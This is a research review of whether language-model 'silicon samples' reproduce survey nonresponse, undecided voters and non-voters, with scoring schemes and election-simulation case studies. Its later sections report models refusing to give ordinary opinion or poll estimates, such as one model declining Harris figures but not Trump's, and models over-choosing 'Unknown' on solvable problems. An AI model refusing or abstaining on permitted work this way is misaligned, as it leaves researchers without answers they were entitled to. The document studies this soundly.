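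"Refused" cannot be placed on such a scale, so Santurkar and colleagues left it out of their main score, renormalised the other options and compared the refusal rates of people and models separately. All nine models rarely refused, some only 1% to 2% of the time. The main score does not reflect the gap in refusals, which appears only in the separate comparison.

Some OpinionQA questions also list "not sure" as an answer, which is harder to place on a scale than the other options. When the last option is a hedge such as "neither", the benchmark assigns it the average position of the other options. A "not sure" scored this way would count as a moderate opinion.

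Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. Their sample questions include "don't know" among the options, and their similarity score covers every option listed, so a model that never uses "don't know" will lose points where it is offered. At least one other question, on sex between unmarried adults, offers four answers and no "don't know".

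Nobody can tell from the score why a simulation lost points. In the invented example, the simulation had the right balance of opinion but no undecided people, and the distance was 29 points. The distance would also be 29 points if a simulation showed a 79 to 21 split for an evenly divided public with no undecided people. The Jensen-Shannon distance, which Durmus and colleagues used, compares each set of results with the average of the two and has the same ambiguity.

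Researchers can also lose indecision by dropping questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers of ten commercial models, prompted without personas, with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey. Some models refused certain questions every time. To compare the models fairly, the researchers kept only the questions that all ten had answered. This removed eight questions, four of which were among those with the most missing human answers.

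The exclusion slightly lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, so it did not make the models look better. But it removed some of the questions that people were least likely to answer, which would be especially useful for testing whether a model reproduces nonresponse.

### When leaving them out is reasonable

Excluding people who have no opinion is appropriate when the goal is to measure how opinion divides among the rest. Pollsters do this when they report vote shares among decided voters. Schuman and Presser's experiments also suggest that, on many subjects, percentages recalculated without these people summarise fairly well where the public leans.

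Some response codes in the Roper questions, such as "don't know/refused", also combine people who lack an opinion with people who won't share one, and no later analysis can separate the two groups.

Some measures also fail if "unsure" answers are kept. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, in its usual direction, becomes infinite when real people choose an option that the simulation never uses. Sun and colleagues used it to compare real and simulated votes for Biden and Trump, and reported an average of 0.0004, where zero is a perfect match. If they had added an "unsure" category, even one real person in it would have made the result infinite, because their simulation could not produce that answer.

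*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* goes further than most studies by checking whether dropping nonresponse affected its results. Of its 5,441 human respondents, 83.8% gave a substantive answer to all ten questions. Deleting the other 16.2% would have changed the make-up of the sample. The study avoided this by deleting only the individual missing answers.

It then tested whether some groups skipped questions more than others, comparing groups on eight characteristics. It measured the differences with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no difference to 1 for a very strong one. Skip rates differed detectably between supporters of different parties on nine of the ten questions, and between men and women on none. The largest V was 0.078, below the usual threshold of 0.1 for a small effect.

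Finally, the study restored nonresponse as an extra category and recalculated the error for 290 combinations of a group and a question. The new errors ranked the combinations in much the same order as the old ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The study concludes that its results do not depend on leaving nonresponse out. That check is reasonable for a paper about socially approved answers, because the aim was to find which groups and questions a model handles relatively badly.

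### Why the ranking stayed the same

The 0.90 figure isn't evidence that the models reproduce nonresponse, because they had no way to produce it. When the study added the extra category, the simulated share in it was zero for every group and every question. Similarly, if every pupil in a class skips the same exam question, the class ranking stays much the same, and the results don't show who could have answered it.

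The arithmetic makes a stable ranking likely whatever the models can do. On eight of the ten questions, human nonresponse was between 12.8% and 13.7%. The study measured error by Jensen-Shannon divergence, the square of the distance that Durmus and colleagues used, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 13% of real people give no answer and no simulated people do, the error on a question changes roughly like this:

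new error ≈ 0.07 + 0.94 × old error

The same formula applies to all eight questions, so their errors grow by similar amounts and stay in nearly the same order. The other two questions had nonresponse of 1.3% and 0.3%, so their errors barely change. The main difference in the ranking is that these two look better compared with the other eight.

A stable order can also hide a large rise in the errors. GPT-4.1-mini, the most accurate of the three models, had an average error of 0.090 over the ten questions. By the formula, an error of that size on one question would rise to about 0.15. Even a simulation that matched the balance of opinion perfectly would have an error of 0.07.

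The result might differ in a survey where nonresponse varies more. In Morris's poll, the "don't know" rate was 3% on Trump and 29% on zoning. By the same calculation, a simulation that got the balance exactly right on both questions would have an error of about 0.015 on Trump and 0.16 on zoning. A ranking that included nonresponse could differ a lot from one that left it out.

Much of the missing data in the ANES questions may also not reflect indecision. ANES interviews people before and after an election, and its variable codes begin with V201 for the first interview and V202 for the second. The codes show that the two questions with almost no missing answers come from the first interview, while all eight with about 13% missing come from the second. Many of those answers are probably missing because people did not take the second interview, which would explain why the rate is so even across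 questions and groups. If so, the appendix mostly describes people who were never asked these questions, and it offers little guidance on "don't know" answers.

### Reporting two numbers

Including "don't know" as an answer when computing a single distance only partly solves the problem. On the zoning question, any simulation with no undecided people gets a distance of exactly 29 points if its share for limiting the rules is between 28% and 57%. A simulation that matched the real split among people with an opinion, 39.4% to 60.6%, would therefore get the same score as one that reported a 57% majority for the wrong side.

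A better scheme gives each question two scores. The first is the opinionation gap, which is simulated opinionation minus real opinionation, so a positive number means the simulated public has too many opinions. The second is the split distance, which compares simulated and real answers among opinion-holders only. This is the usual renormalised score, so researchers who already calculate it only need to add the opinionation gap.

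| Real public and simulation (for / against / don't know) | Single distance, "don't know" included | Opinionation gap | Split distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris's zoning poll: 28/43/29 and 59/41/0 | 31 | +29 | 19.6 |
| Invented even split: 35.5/35.5/29 and 50/50/0 | 29 | +29 | 0 |
| Invented rival on zoning: 28/43/29 and 43/28/29 | 15 | 0 | 21.1 |

In the table, "for" on zoning means in favor of limiting the rules. The first two simulations have the same opinionation gap, but only the first is also wrong about which side people take. The third is wrong only about which side people take.

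The gap between human and simulated opinionation (the share of respondents who give an opinion) is meaningful only if the model has the same answer options as the human respondents. If the model could not answer "don't know", the report should list "not tested" instead of a gap, because the researcher fixed the simulated opinionation at 100%. Refusals should have their own line wherever the survey recorded them separately. If the answers form a scale, the Wasserstein distance is a better choice for comparing how the opinions split.

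Both scores are uncertain, especially in small samples. In a simple random sample of 1,500 people with a true opinionation of 71%, chance can move the measured figure by about 2.3 points either way. The split distance becomes unreliable when few respondents give an opinion, and it is undefined when nobody does. In the Singapore study, where roughly nine in ten simulated answers about social conflict seem to have been "hard to say", the split would be calculated from the remaining tenth.

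Averaging over questions can also hide errors. A simulation with a gap of +20 points on one question and −20 on another has an average gap of zero, so researchers should report the average absolute gap as well. Reporting opinionation gaps separately for each group would show whether the right kinds of people are undecided in the simulation.

Neither score measures how one person's answers fit together. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* adjusted simulated samples to bring the totals for each question closer to the human totals. The simulated respondents still covered real people's combinations of answers less well than a Gaussian copula did, a statistical model that preserves the links between questions. Researchers should therefore count each simulated respondent's "don't know" answers too, and compare these counts with those of human respondents.

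## Can models simulate undecided voters and people who will not vote?

People may be unsure whether to vote, whom to vote for, or both. Researchers have tested simulated turnout a few times and found it much too high in some cases and much too low in others. These studies did not measure whether simulated voters were undecided between parties.

### How polls record each kind

Before an election, pollsters usually ask people how likely they are to vote, then leave out those who seem unlikely to or give their answers less weight. They ask separately which party people would choose. People surveyed after an election report whether they voted and for whom. These surveys include non-voters but no undecided voters, so researchers can use them to test whether a simulation reproduces abstention, but not indecision.

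Kreiss and Augustin (2023) point out in *Consideration Set Sampling to Analyze Undecided Respondents* that people who haven't settled on a party can respond to an ordinary poll in three ways. They can more or less arbitrarily name one of the parties they are considering, drop out, or tick "don't know". None of these records which parties they are choosing between.

Pollsters often drop undecided voters and people who will not vote, then rescale the remaining party shares to total 100%. This gives the right forecast only if the undecided eventually split between the parties in the same proportions as the decided.

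### Recording the parties a voter still considers

In *Towards a Paradigmatic Shift in Pre-Election Polling Adequately Including Still Undecided Voters*, Kreiss and Augustin (2021) tried a different question with the polling firm Civey for the 2021 German federal election. Respondents first said whether they were certain of their choice. Those who were certain named one party, and the others listed every party they were still considering. Each answer is therefore a set of parties, containing one party for a decided voter and several for an undecided one.

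Civey ran the poll three times with separate samples. Two months before the election, 1,311 of 5,076 people were undecided, or about 26% (the 2023 paper gives 22.8% for this wave). One month before, 837 of 5,001 were undecided (17%), and in the last week 533 of 4,730 were (11%). Most of the undecided people in the last wave were choosing between two parties. The largest group was undecided between the centre-left Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens, and the next largest between the centre-right Christian Democrats and the free-market FDP.

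The undecided also differed demographically from the decided. Kreiss and Augustin modelled how people's answers related to their age, sex, region, purchasing power and local population density, treating each common set of parties as its own political position. People over 65 were much less likely to be torn between the SPD and the Greens than their support for either party alone would suggest. The published estimates have no confidence intervals, so it is hard to say how reliable any single difference is. Demographic differences don't prove that the undecided went on to vote differently, but they make it risky to assume that the undecided voted like everyone else.

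To illustrate what the extra question adds, suppose that in a poll of 1,000 people, 400 have decided on party A, 350 on B and 150 on C, while 60 are torn between A and B and 40 between B and C.

| Party | Drop the undecided | Split the undecided within their sets | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.4% | 43.2% | 40–46% |
| B | 38.9% | 40.6% | 35–45% |
| C | 16.7% | 16.2% | 15–19% |

Dropping undecided voters amounts to assuming they would split like the other 900. That would count about ten of the 60 people torn between A and B as voters for C, a party they have already ruled out.

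The next column keeps people within their sets. It assumes that an undecided person chooses among the remaining parties in the same proportions as decided voters do:

chance of choosing A from {A, B} = A's share among the decided ÷ (A's share + B's share)

This assigns 32 of the 60 to A and 28 to B. Kreiss and Augustin did the same but estimated the shares separately for people with different characteristics. They call the assumption "disputable and intuitive", since no pre-election poll can test it.

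The last column gives a range for each party without assuming how the undecided will choose. A party's lower limit counts only the people who have decided on it, and its upper limit adds everyone still considering it. These ranges are wide, so Kreiss and Augustin also computed narrower ones, assuming that each party wins between 20% and 80% of the people considering it.

In the last wave, splitting the undecided within their sets changed the German forecast only slightly, raising the FDP and lowering the far-right AfD. The differences were larger in earlier waves, when more people were undecided. But the full ranges were still wide in the final week. Two of the coalitions under discussion would win at least half the seats however the undecided voted, and six could do so if the undecided chose their parties. Combining parties into coalitions removes some of the uncertainty, because a person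 torn between the SPD and the Greens is a certain vote for a coalition that includes both.

A persona that must name one party is in the same position as an undecided person in an ordinary poll. Even adding a "don't know" option would recover only part of what the German voters could say.

### Too many non-voters in Germany

The simulation in *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) included not voting as an option. It used the German Longitudinal Election Study, an academic survey, to build a persona for each of 1,905 people who had reported what they did in the 2017 federal election. Each persona gave the person's demographics, religiosity, ideology, party attachment and views on immigration and inequality. The study then prompted GPT-3.5 to complete a sentence about whether the person had voted and for which party.

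To account for non-voters, the researchers ended the prompt with the German for "I have" and left out the final "voted", which would have made it harder for the model to complete the sentence with "not". They also kept "did not vote" and "invalid vote" as separate outcomes.

About 11% of the real respondents said they hadn't voted, against 16.5% of the simulated ones. GPT-3.5 was also poor at identifying the non-voters. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real non-voters it found with the share of its predicted non-voters who were real, was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Picking the same number of people at random would score about 0.13. The published figures imply that the model found about a third of the real non-voters, and that roughly four in five of the people it called non-voters had reported voting.

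A regression using the same information did badly, scoring 0.35, even though it was fitted to the survey's own answers. A short description of someone evidently leaves out much of what makes them not vote in a particular election.

GPT-3.5 gave absurd reasons for some of the simulated abstentions. In 16 completions, it treated people aged 58 to 94 as too old to vote, and in 51 it treated the person as too young. Half of those it considered too young would have been adults in 2017 on any reading of their age. These cases were too few to explain the excess of non-voters, but they show that a simulated abstention can come from a factual mistake rather than anything like a lack of interest.

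The personas may have added to the problem. The survey asked whether the government should reduce income differences, and the middle answer was "Teils/teils", roughly "partly yes, partly no". The prompt described this mixed or neutral view as having no opinion on the matter. This wording appeared in about 13% of the personas and might make those people sound less engaged than they were. The researchers did not test whether it affected predicted turnout.

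The researchers also removed some possible signs of indecision when they reran prompts that hadn't produced a usable vote. At first, 1,427 of the 9,525 completions (five for each persona) had no usable vote. After up to two reruns, 87 still had none. Some of the discarded text was cut off or named a party that didn't exist, so not all of it should be counted as indecision. But the people who still had no prediction at the end were more likely to place themselves in the political centre, and two thirds of them identified with no party, compared with 22% of everyone else.

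The survey understates non-voting. Official turnout in 2017 was about 76%, so around 24% of eligible Germans did not vote, more than twice the survey's share. Non-voters are harder to recruit for surveys, and some people who did not vote say they did. GPT-3.5's estimate of 16.5% was closer to the actual rate than the survey's. This is probably luck, because the personas described the survey's respondents, and most of those the model classed as non-voters had reported voting.

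### Too few non-voters in Europe

In the 2024 European Parliament election, the error went the other way. In *United in Diversity?* (2024), Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues asked three models to predict the behaviour of about 26,000 eligible voters in all 27 member states. The personas came from a survey taken about a year earlier by Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll. According to LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024), the team made its predictions before the election, so the models could not have learned the result from their training data.

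The prompt listed the main parties and asked whether the person would vote and, if so, for whom. It told the model to answer with only "No" or a party name if possible. These options allowed a simulated person to abstain but not to be undecided.

A talk on the project, von der Heyde's *United in Diversity?* (2025), reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83%, while the actual average was 49%. Eurobarometer's *EU Post-Electoral Survey 2024* (2024) puts turnout for the EU as a whole at 51%. Actual turnout varied more between countries than the predictions did, and the model came closest in countries where many people voted. Whether voting was compulsory made no difference to its predictions.

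The turnout predictions were even worse when the prompts included only demographic details and left out political interest and attitudes to the EU. Prompting in a country's own language also tended to make them worse than prompting in English. Meta's Llama 3.1 overstated turnout by more than GPT-4 Turbo did. The third model, Mistral 7B, could not do the task and tended to reply that the answer was hard to know.

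"Don't know" disappears from many simulations because it is rarely the most likely answer for any one persona. This explanation doesn't fit non-voting well, because abstaining was the most common choice among eligible Europeans. If half of them stay at home and the largest party wins 30% of the votes, only 15% of eligible people vote for it. A model with accurate estimates that always chose the most likely outcome would therefore predict too many non-voters. It could predict too few if it predicted turnout first and answered "yes" for everyone with a slightly better than even chance of voting. Otherwise, a model that predicted too few must have overestimated how many of these people would vote.

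The personas also explain some of the gap. People who agree to a Eurobarometer interview are probably more likely to vote than people who don't, and weighting the sample by demographics only partly corrects this. Even a perfect simulation of the interviewees might have overstated turnout, though this seems unlikely to explain all 34 points.

The party results were also poor. GPT-4 Turbo predicted the correct winner in 11 of the 27 countries, and its vote shares were off by an average of 7 to 15 points, depending on the country. These models and those in the German study are now old, so the errors of current models may differ in size.

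### Asking for a probability of voting

A more recent study asked models for probabilities, which should keep some of the uncertainty that single answers lose. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election using personas based on 3,880 respondents to a survey designed to represent Czech adults. Each persona included eight demographic or geographic characteristics, the person's view of their own living standard, and their interest in politics.

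Four OpenAI models received the personas in Czech. They had to return the probability that the person had voted and, assuming the person had, a probability for each of nine party options. The example prompt ends with "In the 2021 parliamentary elections, I voted for:", which presupposes that the person voted, even though the models also had to estimate how likely that was.

To get a national result, Neruda and colleagues split each simulated person's vote among the parties. A person with an 80% chance of voting and a 50% chance of choosing a given party adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 votes to that party. The researchers then divided each party's total by the total for all parties.

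In the best cases, the simulated vote shares differed from the official result by an average of about 2.5 percentage points. Across nine options, an error of that size means around 11% of the simulated vote went to the wrong party. The paper calls this comparable to high-quality pre-election polls, a comparison that favours the models. The polls dated from late summer, before a large late shift of voters between the two main opposition coalitions, while the models' training data ran to at least October 2023, two years after the election. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly for the result, its average error was only 0.5 points.

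The turnout probabilities were much less consistent between models.

| Model | Respondents with a zero chance of voting | Respondents with no party preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.65% | 2.65% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 61.37% | 62.14% |

GPT-4.1-nano gave more than six in ten people a zero chance of voting. Even if everybody else had voted, its simulated turnout would have been under 39%, while the official figure was about 65%. The two larger models never gave anybody a zero chance, which is sensible but is weak evidence of accuracy, because the same would be true of a model that gave every person a 95% chance of voting. The paper compares the simulated vote shares with the official result but does not compare turnout.

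The simulated people with no party preference were mostly those the models had already given a zero chance of voting. For GPT-4o-mini, the two groups were identical. For GPT-4.1-nano, 95% of those without a preference had a zero chance of voting. This makes some sense, because the question was whom the person chose if they voted, which has no answer for somebody who certainly didn't. But real non-voters often prefer a party, and a survey could record that preference.

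The remaining 5%, about 120 people, might have voted but had no preference. They are the closest the study comes to simulating undecided voters, although they could equally be faulty outputs. Either way, they did not affect the result, because a person with a zero probability for every party adds nothing to any party's total. Altogether, fewer than 1,400 of GPT-4.1-nano's 3,880 simulated people contributed to its vote shares.

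### Why vote shares can be right when turnout is wrong

A party's vote share is its votes divided by all votes, so an error that multiplies both by the same factor cancels out. Suppose an electorate is half young and half old, and party A has the support of 60% of the young and 40% of the old.

| | Turnout among the young | Turnout among the old | Overall turnout | Party A's vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
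| Real election | 40% | 80% | 60% | 46.7% |
| Simulation 1 | 48% | 96% | 72% | 46.7% |
| Simulation 2 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50.0% |

Simulation 1 makes everyone 1.2 times as likely to vote as they really were, so its turnout is 12 points too high, but its vote share is exactly right. Simulation 2 overstates turnout by 30 points and doesn't show older people voting more than younger people, yet its vote share for A is only 3.3 points too high. If it also understated A's support by 3.3 points in both age groups, the two errors would cancel and the share would appear exactly right.

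Turnout errors distort vote shares only when they are larger among one party's supporters than another's. A simulation can therefore predict vote shares accurately and still be wrong about how many people vote or which groups stay home. A campaign deciding where to spend money on turnout would need to know both.

A correct vote share doesn't show how many people are undecided. A simulation that lets people split their votes gives each party 50% both when the electorate is evenly divided between firm supporters of A and B and when everybody is torn between the two.

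American simulations often use an even narrower format. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes about 330,000 simulated voters in the 2024 presidential election, each represented only by a probability of choosing Kamala Harris. The model predicted the winner correctly in 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, DC), one more than the earlier system used for comparison, but its errors on vote shares were about twice as large. A model can get a state's winner right even when its vote shares are wrong. In this format, a person who would have stayed at home still counts as a full vote, and one who was torn counts as half a vote for each candidate.

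Looking inside a model can't show whether it simulates undecided voters and nonvoters if the study leaves them out. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, studied 14 open models by finding the parts of each network associated with six German parties and measuring how strongly different personas activated them. The models' preferences were less spread out across the parties than those of real voters. But the prompt ended with "I vote for the party", and the analysis covered only those six parties, so neither abstention nor indecision could appear.

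Research on voting advice has a similar gap. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave models the policy positions of respondents to a survey on the 2025 German election and compared the recommended party with the one each person had chosen. It left out non-voters because they had not chosen a party to compare with the recommendation. That is reasonable for its purpose, but people who did not vote because they were unsure may be among those most likely to want such advice.

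The German polls with sets of parties could be used to test simulated indecision directly. A researcher could put Civey's two questions to personas built from its respondents, then compare the personas with the real respondents on how many are undecided, which parties the undecided are considering and what kinds of people they are. Reproducing the change over time would be demanding. The share of undecided people fell from about 26% to 11% in less than two months, while the electorate's age, education and income hardly changed. Personas with only those details would be the same at both dates, so a model would have to infer from the date alone that more people had decided.

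## When a model picks "don't know" or declines to answer, does it behave like an undecided person?

The evidence so far suggests that it usually does not. Some models pick "don't know" largely because the list includes an extra option. Others refuse a subject that their developers have probably trained them to avoid, or reach a length limit before the questionnaire ends. A data file can record each of these as a person without an opinion, so a simulation could match the human rate of nonresponse for reasons unrelated to the people it describes.

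### Adding or removing the option

When a survey openly offers "don't know", people without a view no longer need the middle of the scale to avoid taking sides, so some of them should leave it. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, looked for this movement in nine models. The models are long out of date, but the design is still useful. The researchers took 126 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, gave each a scale with a middle option such as "neither favor nor oppose", and made a second version with "don't know" added at the end. Each model answered each version 50 times. The researchers then calculated

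fall = middle option's share without "don't know" − its share with "don't know"

which should be positive if a model reacts as people do. As a check, they also scrambled the spelling of the questions in three ways that don't change people's answers. A human-like model would show a fall when "don't know" appeared and no change when the spelling went wrong.

| Model | Fall in middle answers (percentage points) | Did scrambled spelling change the middle share? |
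|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3 | No |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.1 | Yes |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4 | No |
| Llama 2 7B chat | −1.3 (not significant) | Yes |
| Llama 2 13B chat | −0.2 (not significant) | Yes |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 1.6 | Yes |
| Solar | 1.9 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −11.9 | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.1 (not significant) | No |

Only Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B and Solar passed both parts, with falls of two to four points. Tjuatja and colleagues did not ask people the altered questions, so we can't tell whether falls of that size are too small. GPT-3.5 Turbo's middle answers rose by 12 points once "don't know" was available, which has no obvious human counterpart. No model matched the human pattern throughout this test and four others based on known quirks of human respondents.

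The measure covers only the middle option, not "don't know" answers. It also excludes refusals, because the researchers repeated each question until the model returned one of the listed letters. They had to leave out GPT-4 because it so rarely gave a valid answer.

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) instead removed the "don't know" option. They asked nine somewhat later models 62 World Values Survey questions, each in 12 versions and 25 times per version, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. Without the option, the answers of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Phi-3.5 hardly changed, while those of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B shifted slightly towards the centre of the scale.

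The larger models' stability may not reflect firm opinions, because removing an option changes little if a model seldom used it. Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-3.5 typically failed to give a substantive answer less than 10% of the time, so few of their answers had to move to another option. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B often failed to do so more than 30% of the time.

Both papers call the effect "opinion floating", but they measure different things. Tjuatja and colleagues count only answers that leave the exact middle, while Rupprecht and colleagues look at whether answers move closer to the centre. Suppose a model gives 100 answers on a scale from 1 to 5. With "don't know" available, it answers "5" 60 times, "4" 20 times and "don't know" 20 times. Without it, the 20 "don't know" answers become "2". The average answer on the scale moves from 4.75 to 4.2, closer to the centre, so opinions have floated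 by Rupprecht and colleagues' definition. They haven't floated by Tjuatja and colleagues' definition, because the model never chose "3" in either version. Schuman and Presser's original floaters were a broader group that also included people who would otherwise have taken a side. Because the two papers' definitions differ, their results can't be combined into one count of models that do or don't float.

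The models in both experiments also answered without personas, so the results describe only how models answer a questionnaire by default. They don't show whether a simulated person who ignores politics would choose "don't know" more often than a simulated activist.

### A middle answer is not always an undecided one

A simulation that rarely produces "don't know" might still express indecision by choosing the middle of the scale, as some people do. When Rupprecht and colleagues added a midpoint to scales that lacked one, answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B shifted towards the centre on scales of every length. On eleven-point scales, every model except the smallest chose the midpoint significantly more often than any other option.

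The benchmark, though, was an even spread across the options, not human answers. With eleven options, an even spread puts only 9% on each, and real people also cluster at the midpoint of long scales. The result shows that these models choose the midpoint more often than an even spread would predict, but not that they choose it more often than people do.

A comparison with real respondents suggests that the label on the middle option matters more than its position. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) built personas from 340 participants in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. They had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash predict each person's answers to two questions about vaccines.

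| Middle option | Real respondents | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Neither agree nor disagree" that vaccines are safe | 26% | 0% | 5% and 1% |
| Middling confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety | 38% | 86% | at least 56% each |

The models overused the middle of the confidence scale, which is a moderate position, and almost never used the neutral option, which commits a person to nothing. Huang and Lee cite earlier survey research that found most people who chose "neither agree nor disagree" had no opinion. If some of the 26% also had no opinion, the models gave them views they didn't have. They also cite a recent comparison in which people chose "not sure" four times as often as simulated respondents (16% against 4%) on opinion questions that offered it.

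The research on hidden "don't know" answers mostly concerned obscure issues. Vaccine safety was a prominent issue in 2022, so more of these neutral respondents may have held a real middle position, but nobody asked them whether they did. Models also don't always avoid noncommittal answers, since GPT-5.4 seems to have overused "hard to say" on one of the Singapore questions.

### A spare option can attract answers by itself

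A model may pick "don't know" far too often when the question has a right answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this "abstention inflation" in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They tested models on 1,000 logic problems, each with some statements and a conclusion that was definitely true or false. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite got about 79% of them right on average. When the researchers added "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by about 20 points.

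The same change had little effect on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and other subjects, where no model chose "Unknown" more than 7.4% of the time on any of the four question sets.

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with words unrelated to the problem. The models chose "Triangular" or "Cerulean" almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown", with differences of at most 6.2 points. One model wrote, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." When the researchers removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these problems and that the extra option had stopped them from doing so.

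The 66% is weaker support for that than it looks. Guessing gives 50% on a true/false problem, so a model that could solve a share *k* of the problems and guessed the rest would score

k + (1 − k)/2

Setting this to 0.66 gives *k* = 0.32, which is consistent with the models solving about a third of these problems and guessing on the rest. The models also abstained more often on problems that needed more reasoning steps, so at least some of the abstention reflected difficulty.

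The extra option also changes the task. If the only choices are true and false, one of them must be right, but once "Unknown" is available, the model also has to rule out that the statements leave the question open. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the problem or because it was unanswerable, and in 95% to 100% of cases the models answered that it was unanswerable. That is a mistaken judgement about the problem, whereas a survey respondent who says "don't know" is describing her own state of mind.

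The experiment is more a warning about surveys than direct evidence about them, because the models had no personas and opinion questions, unlike the experiment's problems, have no correct answer. A policy question with two sides and a "don't know" option resembles a true/false problem with "Unknown" added, but Morris's zoning question had that form and GPT-4o-mini never chose "don't know". Ling's team also used small models. In tests on Google's open Gemma models, training to follow instructions sharply increased abstention in small models, but most of that increase was gone in the largest, which had 31 billion parameters. The best current models may therefore show little increase.

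The nonsense-word test is still worth using. No sensible respondent would answer "Cerulean" to a question about zoning, so if simulated respondents choose it about as often as they choose "don't know", the researcher has good reason to doubt that they choose "don't know" for its meaning. This wouldn't be proof, because a model that really was uncertain might choose any spare option, as the quoted answer suggests.

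### Refusals that belong to the model

A model can also decline to answer at all, and whether it does often depends on the prompt in ways that have no parallel in a human sample. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four experiments on whether people judge policies by the arguments or by what their party wants. Ten models read the original materials and rated their support for each policy, in most runs without a persona. The team dropped a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any version of the experiment. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included for all four experiments.

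Which answers went missing depended on the model and on details of the prompt:

- In an experiment on a 2007 energy law, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 left many blanks when the prompt didn't mention having to justify anything. Claude 3 Haiku left them only when the prompt said it would have to justify its party affiliation.
- In an experiment on new technologies, Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to answer about fracking, while Claude 3 Haiku had more trouble with carbon nanotubes.
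- In an experiment on oil drilling and immigration, six models left most of their blanks in the version that gave no arguments for or against the policy.

The models' explanations suggest that the last pattern has a different cause than it would in people, who are more likely to say they have no view when they have heard nothing about a policy. According to Pate and colleagues, some models resisted answering on the grounds that an AI has no opinions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the final analysis leaves out, answered the no-argument version 6 times out of 47 for drilling and never for immigration. Claude 3 Haiku's trouble with party affiliation is also understandable, because without a persona it had no party to justify.

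The original prompt asked for only numbers. When the researchers told five of the models to explain their reasoning before answering, those models gave nearly all of the answers that had been missing. GPT-4o mini was the main exception, with 18 of 47 answers still missing in one version. The models had learned nothing new about energy or immigration between the two prompts, so most of the blanks can't have meant that they lacked knowledge or were undecided.

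Refusals can depend on which politician the question names. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, used a record of near-daily questions put to about a dozen systems during the 2024 American election campaign. One question asked what percentages of voters would rate a candidate favourably, rate them unfavourably or not answer. GPT-4 and the offline version of Gemini 1.0 Pro gave no usable figures for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Claude 3 Haiku gave figures for Trump but not for Harris, often replying that it would avoid speculation and partisan predictions. Parikh and colleagues suspect the cause was safety rules that developers adopted before the election, but they could not confirm this.

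On one September day in the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet forecast 42% favourable, 51% unfavourable and 7% "omit" for Harris, and explained that the 7% stood for voters who might be undecided or choose not to answer. This is a prediction about the public that can be checked against a poll. Claude 3 Haiku's refusal contains no such prediction, and a researcher who coded it as "no answer" would end up with a simulated public that had ordinary views about Trump and none about Harris.

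Dropping the models that refuse also distorts the results. Parikh and colleagues point out that the remaining models may be those most likely to produce confident numbers. All nine of them overestimated Harris's popularity.

Model refusals and human nonresponse sometimes fall on the same questions. In the European Social Survey data that Wightman and colleagues used, the questions people most often left unanswered asked them to place themselves on a left-right scale (14.9%) and to say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). For each question, at least one model refused every time. Perhaps the sensitivity of the subjects explains both. But a model that always refuses greatly overstates nonresponse, and it can't distinguish the people who wouldn't answer from the majority who would.

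Rupprecht and colleagues found a similar all-or-nothing gap between topics. On questions about how elections are run, Qwen2.5-7B failed to give an answer on the scale in 91.3% of cases, which they think may be due to content restrictions. When they told the models that the research was important and that the models had better not refuse, the larger models refused slightly less or as often as before, but Qwen2.5-7B and another Chinese model, Yi-1.5-6B, refused more often.

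### Answers lost to technical limits

Some answers are missing for technical reasons unrelated to the subject. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) asked five models to invent 1,000 students each and complete a 44-question form about study habits for every student. They avoided the 81-question version because long prompts and replies were more likely to hit length limits or fail without an error message. They call the resulting gaps "artificial missingness". Even with 44 questions, replies often went wrong towards the end. Removing unusable records left between 606 (Mistral Large) and 984 (GPT-4o) students per model. The discarded values included scores of 8, 9 and 71 on a scale that ended at 7.

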